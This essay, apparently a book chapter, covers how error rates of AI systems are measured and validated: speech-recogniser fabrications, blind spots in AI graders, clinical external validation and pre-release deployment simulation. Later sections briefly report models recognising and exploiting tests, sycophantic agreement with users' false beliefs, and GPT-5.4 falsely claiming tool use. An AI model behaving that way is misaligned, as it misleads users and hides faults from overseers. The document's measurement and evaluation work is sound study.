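Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic quality gate flagged no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The agent's common problems included losing track of the basket and mishandling a customer's confirmation. The Rogan and Gladen correction can't help here. When the observed rate is zero, its numerator is specificity − 1, which is never above zero, so the formula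 never gives a positive error rate.

The language model behind the gate had flagged many of the problems, writing notes about suspected faults in 125 of one set of 220 conversations. But it could give scores only for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalising the reply. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about baskets or confirmations under brand voice. The developers had built the gate to react only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so it ignored these scores, and a better model would not have solved the problem. The study covers one product and deliberately difficult test conversations, so the proportion missed could be quite different elsewhere.

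People miss errors too, so a single reviewer's count is usually too low. When two annotators independently read 80 of these conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

### How the AphasiaBank study found its fabrications

Koenecke and colleagues used no AI grader, but their method also left most transcripts unreviewed. Their program compared two Whisper runs and flagged an utterance for review only if the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had produced more words than the speaker said.

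This rule saved work because Whisper's fabrications often changed from one run to the next, as with the mixing bowl and the egg wash. But it could not catch a fabrication that came out the same both times, so Koenecke and colleagues expect their count to be too low. Stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" seem especially likely to repeat word for word.

Because the program required extra words, it would also have missed a fabrication that shortened the transcript by replacing a long sentence with a short one. The researchers left out text in foreign languages because they lacked the resources to check it.

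Medical testing has the same problem. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discusses studies that run two tests on everyone and investigate only the disagreements. It points out that two tests can agree and both be wrong. To estimate accuracy without bias, researchers must check at least some of the cases where the tests agree, using the reference standard rather than running the same test again.

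The 187 confirmed cases are still valid, because people compared them with what the speaker had said. But nobody knows how many fabrications the other 12,953 utterances contain. Reviewers could have estimated the number by reading a random 300 of them. If they had found three fabrications, the estimated total would have risen by about 130 utterances, taking the rate from 1.4% to 2.4%.

The study's figures also mix two denominators. Of the 13,140 utterances, 187 produced a fabrication in at least one of the two runs, which is 1.4%. The two runs together made 26,280 transcripts, of which 312 contained a fabrication, which is 1.2%. Koenecke and colleagues write at one point that 1.4% of transcriptions had fabrications, but that is the rate for utterances. Someone who transcribes a recording once faces the 1.2% rate. (The control group's rate was also 1.2%, by coincidence. That figure counts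 utterances that failed at least once.)

The difference is small here because the two runs mostly failed on the same utterances. If the runs had failed independently, only about two utterances would have failed in both, but 125 did. When errors are more random, the "failed at least once" rate keeps rising as researchers add runs. A study that ran a system twice and another that ran it ten times could then report very different rates.

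### From utterances to whole recordings

People who use a transcript care whether there is a fabrication anywhere in it. If each utterance has a chance p of containing one, and utterances fail independently, then for a recording of n utterances

chance of at least one fabrication = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The utterances in the AphasiaBank study averaged ten seconds, so a ten-minute recording has about 60. At an error rate of 1.2% per utterance, the chance of at least one error in the recording is 1 − 0.988^60, or 52%.

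| Length of recording | Utterances | Expected fabrications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 0.4 | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 22 minutes | 132 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 360 | 4.3 | 99% |

A recogniser can therefore fabricate text in only about 1% of utterances and still do so in eight out of ten transcripts. A University of Michigan researcher gave the Associated Press the second figure for transcripts of public meetings. A recogniser that fabricates text in 1.2% of utterances would reach that figure with recordings only 22 minutes long. If the meetings lasted an hour, a rate of 0.45% per utterance would be enough.

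This doesn't confirm the researcher's count, and the conversion is rough. Koenecke and colleagues gave Whisper one utterance at a time, but Whisper normally processes a long recording in 30-second stretches, and its error rate per ten seconds may differ between the two.

The bigger assumption is that errors are independent. Fabrications probably cluster, because some recordings have noisy rooms or long silences and others don't. Suppose half of all ten-minute recordings have a rate of 2.2% per utterance and the other half 0.2%. The average is still 1.2%, but the share of recordings with at least one fabrication falls from 52% to about 43%. In principle, that share could be anywhere from 1.2%, if every utterance in the affected recordings is fabricated, to 72%, if no recording has more than one fabrication. Researchers who want the rate per document should therefore check whole documents.

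### How many outputs to check

A test that finds no fabrications shows only that they are rarer than some limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / n.

If reviewers check 100 outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in 1,000 outputs, the limit is 0.3%.

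A team can use the same calculation to decide how many outputs to check. If 1.2% of utterances contain a fabrication, the team must check about 250 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, it must check about 3,000, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000. Even 30,000 is less than a hundredth of the 3.8 million outputs that the Rogan and Gladen correction would need.

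The rule of three only works if the checker can recognise an error. A reviewer who spots 90% of fabrications needs about 276 utterances instead of 250. If the checker can't detect the error at all, no number of utterances is enough. The coffee brand's quality gate passed all 100 conversations it checked, so a manager who trusted it and applied the rule would have concluded that the failure rate was below 3%.

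Finding one fabrication is also much easier than measuring the rate. At a rate of 1.2%, a sample of 250 utterances would contain three fabrications on average, but if a sample contained exactly three, the true rate could be from about 0.25% to 3.5%. A team needs about 11,400 independent utterances to estimate a rate of 1.2% to within 0.2 percentage points. The AphasiaBank study had more than that, and treating its utterances as independent would give an interval of about 1.2% to 1.6% around its rate of 1.4%.

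But the utterances came from 437 people, about 30 from each. If some voices or microphones provoke fabrications more than others, the 30th utterance from a speaker adds less information than the first utterance from somebody new. The FDA's formulas assume one sample per patient for a similar reason, and the guidance tells companies with repeated samples to consult its statisticians. The usual adjustment is to divide the sample size by

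design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of utterances per speaker and ρ measures how alike one speaker's utterances are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical results. Koenecke and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.05, the design effect would be about 2.5, the 13,140 utterances would be worth about 5,400 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.1% to 1.7%.

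Researchers can also allow for clustering by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled the 82 papers in its sample 10,000 times, keeping all the comments on a paper together, and recalculated the rate each time.

Clustering matters most in small tests. With the same ρ, 250 utterances from ten speakers give only as much information as about 114 independent ones, and the chance of seeing no instance of an error that occurs in 1.2% of utterances is well above 5%. A team that can check only 250 utterances learns more by taking one from each of 250 people.

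## External validation: testing in the setting of use

A team that checks a random sample of outputs against the truth gets a sound error rate for the place and time the sample came from. The rate may differ at another hospital, where the microphones and patients are different. Medical researchers therefore ask for external validation, testing the finished system on data from a setting that was not used in its development.

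### Types of validation

In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) distinguish internal validation from three types of external validation. The right-hand column applies their definitions to a speech recogniser that a company developed on recordings from one clinic.

| Type | Where the test cases come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The same population as the training cases | Recordings the company held back |
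| Temporal | The same place at a later time | The same clinic a year later |
| Geographic | Another place | A clinic in another city |
| Domain | A different kind of patient or setting | Emergency calls |

Developers often do internal validation by splitting their data into five or ten parts, training on all but one, testing on the part left out, and repeating until every part has served as the test. This shows whether a system has just memorised its training cases, but not how well it will work on data from elsewhere, because every part comes from the same source. The speech recognisers that trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and beat people on other LibriSpeech audiobooks had passed an internal validation.

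According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, validation is a stronger test when the new patients differ more from those used to develop the tool. But the strongest test isn't always the most useful, and De Hond and colleagues argue that the type of validation should match the intended use. A hospital that built a tool for its own wards mainly needs to know whether it will still work next year, while a company selling to hundreds of hospitals needs evidence from many places.

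### Discrimination and calibration

A system that estimates risk can fail in two separate ways. It can rank patients badly, or it can rank them well and get the rates wrong. Discrimination is the ability to rank, and researchers usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one,

with ties counting as half. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to be ill. A simple check is

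observed-to-expected ratio = number of cases that occurred / sum of the predicted risks,

which should be near 1.

Halving every risk a model predicts doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change the AUC, but it halves the predicted number of cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the real example of EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

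| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted death rate | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

EuroSCORE's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so it still separated riskier patients from safer ones, but by the end it predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. Care had improved, and surgeons may have become willing to operate on sicker people.

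Van Calster and colleagues find that calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model moves to a new place or time. Something similar applies to AI benchmarks. A leaderboard can correctly rank two recognisers but give a poor idea of how often either will fail in a particular clinic. A buyer needs the ranking to choose between products, but anyone deciding whether to use one at all needs the failure rate.

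### Chest X-rays in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) wrote that nobody had yet checked whether neural networks for reading X-rays worked outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new patients.

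| Training images | AUC, same source | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

All five external results were lower than the internal ones, and three of the drops were statistically significant. The other two were in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, so a real drop in Indiana could easily have failed to reach significance.

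Training on more data barely improved the network, despite its AUC of 0.931. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital's images separately, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on a single source.

This result comes from how AUC counts pairs. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. At those rates, roughly 73% of all the pairs in the combined test match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A program that recognises only the hospital gets all of those pairs right. It gets half credit on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried a rule of this kind and measured 0.861.

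One of their networks, trained to recognise which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It detected the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether networks used this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how many of the pneumonia cases came from each.

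| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% Mount Sinai, 1% NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% Mount Sinai, 0.1% NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the internal AUC rose by 0.16, but performance in Indiana did not improve. The table shows a fall in Indiana, but that fall is uncertain because the intervals overlap. The results were similar when the NIH had the higher rate.

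Calibration was even worse. On a graph of actual against predicted rates, the slope should be 1, but it ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at the NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at the NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

The researchers had no analysis plan in advance, and possible pneumonia was more readily labeled positive at Mount Sinai than at the other sites, so part of the gap may reflect different reference standards. Training and testing at a single hospital wouldn't remove the problem, because departments within a hospital can differ too. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell the wards' portable scans from the emergency department's every time, and the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and had different rates of pneumonia.

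Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar result for hip X-rays. A network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on a random part of its own dataset. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age and similar traits, and on details such as the scanner model, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems had already put its sepsis model into hundreds of US hospitals before outsiders measured its accuracy, whereas no hospital was using the networks that Zech and colleagues studied. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and quick treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a risk score, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

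*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The software had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The model's AUC was 0.63. The paper reports enough figures to fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table comparing alerts with sepsis cases.

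| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors had already spotted many of the 843 patients it caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 could have sped up treatment.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides used different reference standards. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored scores produced after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh,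 one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

A sepsis warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor knows the patient has sepsis. The first version of one widely used sepsis model took antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treating an infection. In 2024 another team tested the model using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

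Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to detect in people who are already very ill.

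Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
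| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Outside testing probably contributed to this improvement. But the second row gives reason for concern about calibration. The score threshold that catches 60% of cases at Michigan is less than half the one that does so at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold.

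Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. If those patients count as missed, the share of sepsis cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%.

The reference standard was also still imperfect, because it required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted those orders. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so alerts are unlikely to have had a large effect on the orders. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

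### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Google had developed a system that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. This was a geographic validation, but it included only "gradable" images, meaning those clear enough to judge.

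Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics to see what happened when they used the system. Without it, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches and waited one to two weeks for answers, so an instant result was a real attraction.

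The system rejected poor photographs, a sensible precaution. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an *MIT Technology Review* article about the study. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. The system also had to upload each photograph, and at one clinic with a slow connection, the staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

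Suppose such a system rejects 21% of images and is right about 95% of the rest. It then gives a correct answer for 0.79 × 95%, or 75%, of the people photographed. An accuracy figure for gradable images can be true and still leave out the patients whose images the system rejected.

In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in the Thai programme, 79.2% of the system's positive results were correct, compared with 75.6% for retina specialists, and 95.5% of its negative results were correct, compared with 92.4% for the specialists. The study concluded that the system performed about as well as the specialists, and that large-scale introduction has to take local conditions and working routines into account. Google's classifier was accurate, but its usefulness depended on the lighting, the internet connection and the referral rules.

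### Effective robustness

Machine learning researchers have their own version of external validation. They call test data "out-of-distribution" when it differs in kind from the training data, and they expect most models to do worse on it. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed measuring whether a model does better than its ordinary score would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the score on the reference test.

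The expected accuracy comes from a line or curve fitted to other models' results on both tests. A model that falls on this line or curve has no effective robustness, however high its scores, because its accuracy drops by the amount expected for its reference score.

Radford and colleagues based OpenAI's case for Whisper on this idea. They used LibriSpeech as the reference test and other speech datasets as the new tests. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 had the same error rate on LibriSpeech, so Whisper's effective robustness relative to wav2vec 2.0 is the difference between their average error rates on the other datasets, which was 16.5 percentage points.

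Radford and colleagues plotted the results of a single human transcriber on the same graph. Models trained on LibriSpeech could equal or beat this person on LibriSpeech, but made about twice as many errors as the person did on the other collections. The Whisper models' results fell roughly where the person's did, which is what OpenAI meant by human-level robustness.

Effective robustness is a poor guide for users because a model's score can rise either when it does better on the new tests or when it does worse on the reference test. The smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, far behind the leaders, but did about as well as the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other collections. It was therefore much more robust by this measure, though someone transcribing phone calls would have noticed little difference between the two.

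### Why many academic test sets are weaker than one test in use

Whisper did well on more than a dozen collections that it hadn't trained on, but these results are weaker evidence than the same number of external validations would be.

Researchers test on existing collections of speech. These are a convenience sample, and nobody chose them to represent the recordings that doctors, journalists or call centres would later feed into Whisper. Good results on all of them suggest that Whisper will do well on another academic collection, but are weaker evidence that it will do well in a consulting room.

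The builders of these collections had also edited them in similar ways, mostly by cutting recordings down to the parts where people speak. Radford and colleagues scored every collection by word error rate, which fabrications barely affect. Averaging over more datasets reduces the effect of any one dataset's quirks, but not of a flaw they all share. If thirteen hospitals all discard unreadable scans, their accuracy figures will agree closely and will all overstate how many patients get a correct answer.

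Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested Whisper on seven sets of long recordings as well as on short clips. The long recordings included podcasts, earnings calls and full interviews, some of them hours long. They resemble ordinary use much more closely than short clips do and would have contained pauses and music, so the choice of recordings doesn't fully explain why the tests missed the fabrications. Counting fabrications on those same recordings would probably have revealed the problem, but the published results give only word error rates.

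Test sets in other fields also share flaws. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on medical questions that come with an image. On a set from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On a set from *JAMA*, its score fell from 86.6% to 82.9% when the images were removed. The researchers then picked 175 questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 37.7% of these right without it, when guessing would give 20%.

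Many of the questions are available online, so the models may have memorised some, and the wrong options can give clues to the right answer. A model could do well on several such benchmarks for either reason. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, but a higher score on questions like these wouldn't show that a model had stopped using the clues.

### When scores on old and new tests move together

There is still a serious case for trusting benchmarks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one. Years of competition on the same images hadn't made the ranking meaningless.

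Researchers have since found this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", in many other pairs of tests. If it held everywhere, a developer could choose the model with the best benchmark score and be fairly confident that it would also be the best in use, even without knowing its error rate there.

It doesn't hold everywhere, and Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an attempt by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues to work out when it misleads. Their example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect.

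| Collapsed lungs detected | Old test, 90% with tubes | New test, 85% with tubes | Before treatment, no tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that looks for tubes | 84% | 81% | 30% |
| Model that looks at lungs | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The first model detects 90% of cases with a tube and 30% of those without. It ranks first on both the old test and the new one, so a researcher who compared the two tests would conclude that the ranking was reliable. But the model misses most cases in an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes.

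When a shortcut works on both tests, models' scores on the two tests move together, and the tests can't reveal which models depend on the shortcut. Salaudeen and Koyejo call such benchmarks misspecified. They found this fault in many image datasets that researchers use to study robustness, and they found misleading shortcuts in a collection of two million online comments. They recommend choosing benchmarks where scores on the two tests don't move together.

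That advice is sound for finding shortcuts, but it goes too far as a judgment of ordinary benchmarks. Some shortcuts also work in the setting of use, and there the usual ranking of models is informative. A developer has to examine the setting to find out whether they do. Even if benchmark scores and accuracy in use fell on a perfect line, the scores could still misstate the error rate, as happened with ImageNet, where the ranking of models held but their error rates rose.

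### Users as part of the setting

A chatbot's setting of use includes the person typing. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised study of people using chatbots, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), with Rebecca Payne and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. The researchers also gave the same situations directly to the models.

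| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. Users often left out details that the models needed and didn't always accept the models' correct suggestions.

The researchers also replaced the people with patients simulated by a language model, but the simulations did not predict the failures. Replaying recorded conversations to a new model has a related weakness, since the recorded users can't react to its answers. All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting information from people, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Measuring it would require tests with people, because a model's own medical score did not predict it.

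Users' moods can matter too. The experiment with warmer chatbots that Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to be by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher. Their warmer models were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the message expressed sadness. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal this because their questions don't express sadness.

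Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose making the user's gain the thing that evaluators measure:

utility = what a person can do after using the system − what they could do before, or without it.

By this measure, the chatbots in the randomised study had no detectable utility for those two tasks, although they could identify the conditions. Mondal and Bhardwaj support their proposal with 28 cases in which benchmark scores and usefulness diverged. The cases show that the problem occurs in medicine, education, law and programming, but a collection of known failures can't show how common it is. Mondal and Bhardwaj also slightly misreport the Epic study, writing that the model wrongly alerted on 18% of patients. That figure includes correct alerts, and the model wrongly alerted on 16%.

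### The test conditions as part of the claim

Testing under conditions that match real use has become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that more models also exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

Data from real use also needs careful reading. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines such data for self-driving cars. California has collected reports of how often test drivers took over from the software, and the federal government collects crash reports. People use these numbers to compare companies, but a company that drives more miles, or in harder traffic, will have more incidents. An early study of Waymo's cars did better by dividing crashes by the 7.14 million miles driven and comparing that rate with human drivers', though its result applies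 only to the kinds of roads and conditions it covered.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the conditions are part of the claim. They want evaluators to state the capability, the outcome they counted, the number of opportunities for it to occur, the setting, how the data were produced and the standard of comparison. They call this an evaluation contract.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reach a similar view from law and measurement theory. In one of their examples, eye screening, a study that compares a system's readings of retinal photographs with specialists' readings supports the claim that the system can detect disease in them. The claim that it can guide referrals in a particular clinic needs separate evidence, and the Thai field study shows why. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions record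 each claim with its evidence and restrict the system's use if the evidence falls short.

When OpenAI claimed that Whisper approaches human-level robustness, it specified a language and a task but not the test conditions. A fuller claim would have said that Whisper, with OpenAI's own safeguards switched on, got about as many words wrong as people do on academic collections and 25 further recordings. That result is still impressive, and stating it this way would have made clear to hospitals that nobody had tested the model on medical consultations.

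### Whether any external test is enough

Van Calster and colleagues point out that patients, equipment and habits differ between places and change over time, so a good result in one hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform in the next. They think researchers should stop calling models "validated". Good results from dozens of places would be reassuring, but would not guarantee good results in a new one.

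Researchers tested one model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths there might also be anywhere from a quarter of what the model predicted to nearly twice as many. In another study, of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank by risk.

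Van Calster and colleagues also object to journals that demand one external validation with every new model, because authors can try several settings and publish only the flattering result. They prefer that researchers test a model in many places and report how much the results vary, and that each hospital then check the model locally before using it and monitor it regularly afterwards.

Testing in the setting of use is more work than most buyers of AI software will do. A large hospital can check a few hundred of its own transcripts, but a doctor working alone probably can't. A general-purpose tool is used in more settings than anyone could test. Developers could reasonably test the few uses they expect to be most common or most dangerous, and say which ones they left out.

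The objection is also weaker than it appears, because a single bad result can refute the claim that a system works everywhere, even though no number of good results can prove it. Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on a single archive of interviews, and that was enough to show that a system with near-human word error rates can still regularly fabricate text.

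## Estimating error rates from real conversations before release

Testing a chatbot in real use is difficult before it exists, but a company replacing an older chatbot already has records of what people ask. OpenAI has started using such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They published the outcomes next to the forecasts, so readers can see where the method worked and where it failed.

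### How deployment simulation works

The developer goes through seven steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
3. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody was tracking.
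5. Freeze the list of faults and the AI graders that mark them.
6. Count the share of new replies with each fault, and publish it as the forecast.
7. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. The simulation might keep the first two questions and their answers, then have GPT-5.4 answer the third. The new model writes only one reply, so the method can't show how the user would have reacted to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their estimates didn't improve much.

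Because the conversations are a random sample, they contain each kind of request in roughly the same proportion as in real use, without anyone having to list the kinds.

The forecast and the outcome are both based on what the graders flag. If a grader misses half the cases of some fault, it will probably miss about half in both measurements, so the forecast can look accurate even though both figures are too low.

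### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved misleading the user. The table shows six of the 20.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
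|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of false claims about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

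OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases the company forecast. If the true rate is 10, an error of that size means forecasting 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

### Comparison with prompts chosen for past failures

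OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models failed. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

To turn scores on the prompts into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each fault through the results of three earlier models:

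log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on the prompts) + β.

A line fitted to only three points can give a forecast that is far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of about 13, so a model can stop failing on old cases and still fail nearly as often on new ones.

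A developer may mainly want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. In the three releases after GPT-5, the rate of a particular kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

This overstates the difference a little. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the set could not show whether the error rate would rise or fall. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. The simulation's three correct predictions on extremism also rest on very little data, because it forecast rates of about 1 per 100,000, or two replies in a sample of 200,000.

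### Comparison with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that each fault will be as common with the new model as with the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it.

They scored a forecast p, for a fault that the graders flagged in K of N replies, by

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N,

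which is lowest on average when p is the true rate. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66. In other words, if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

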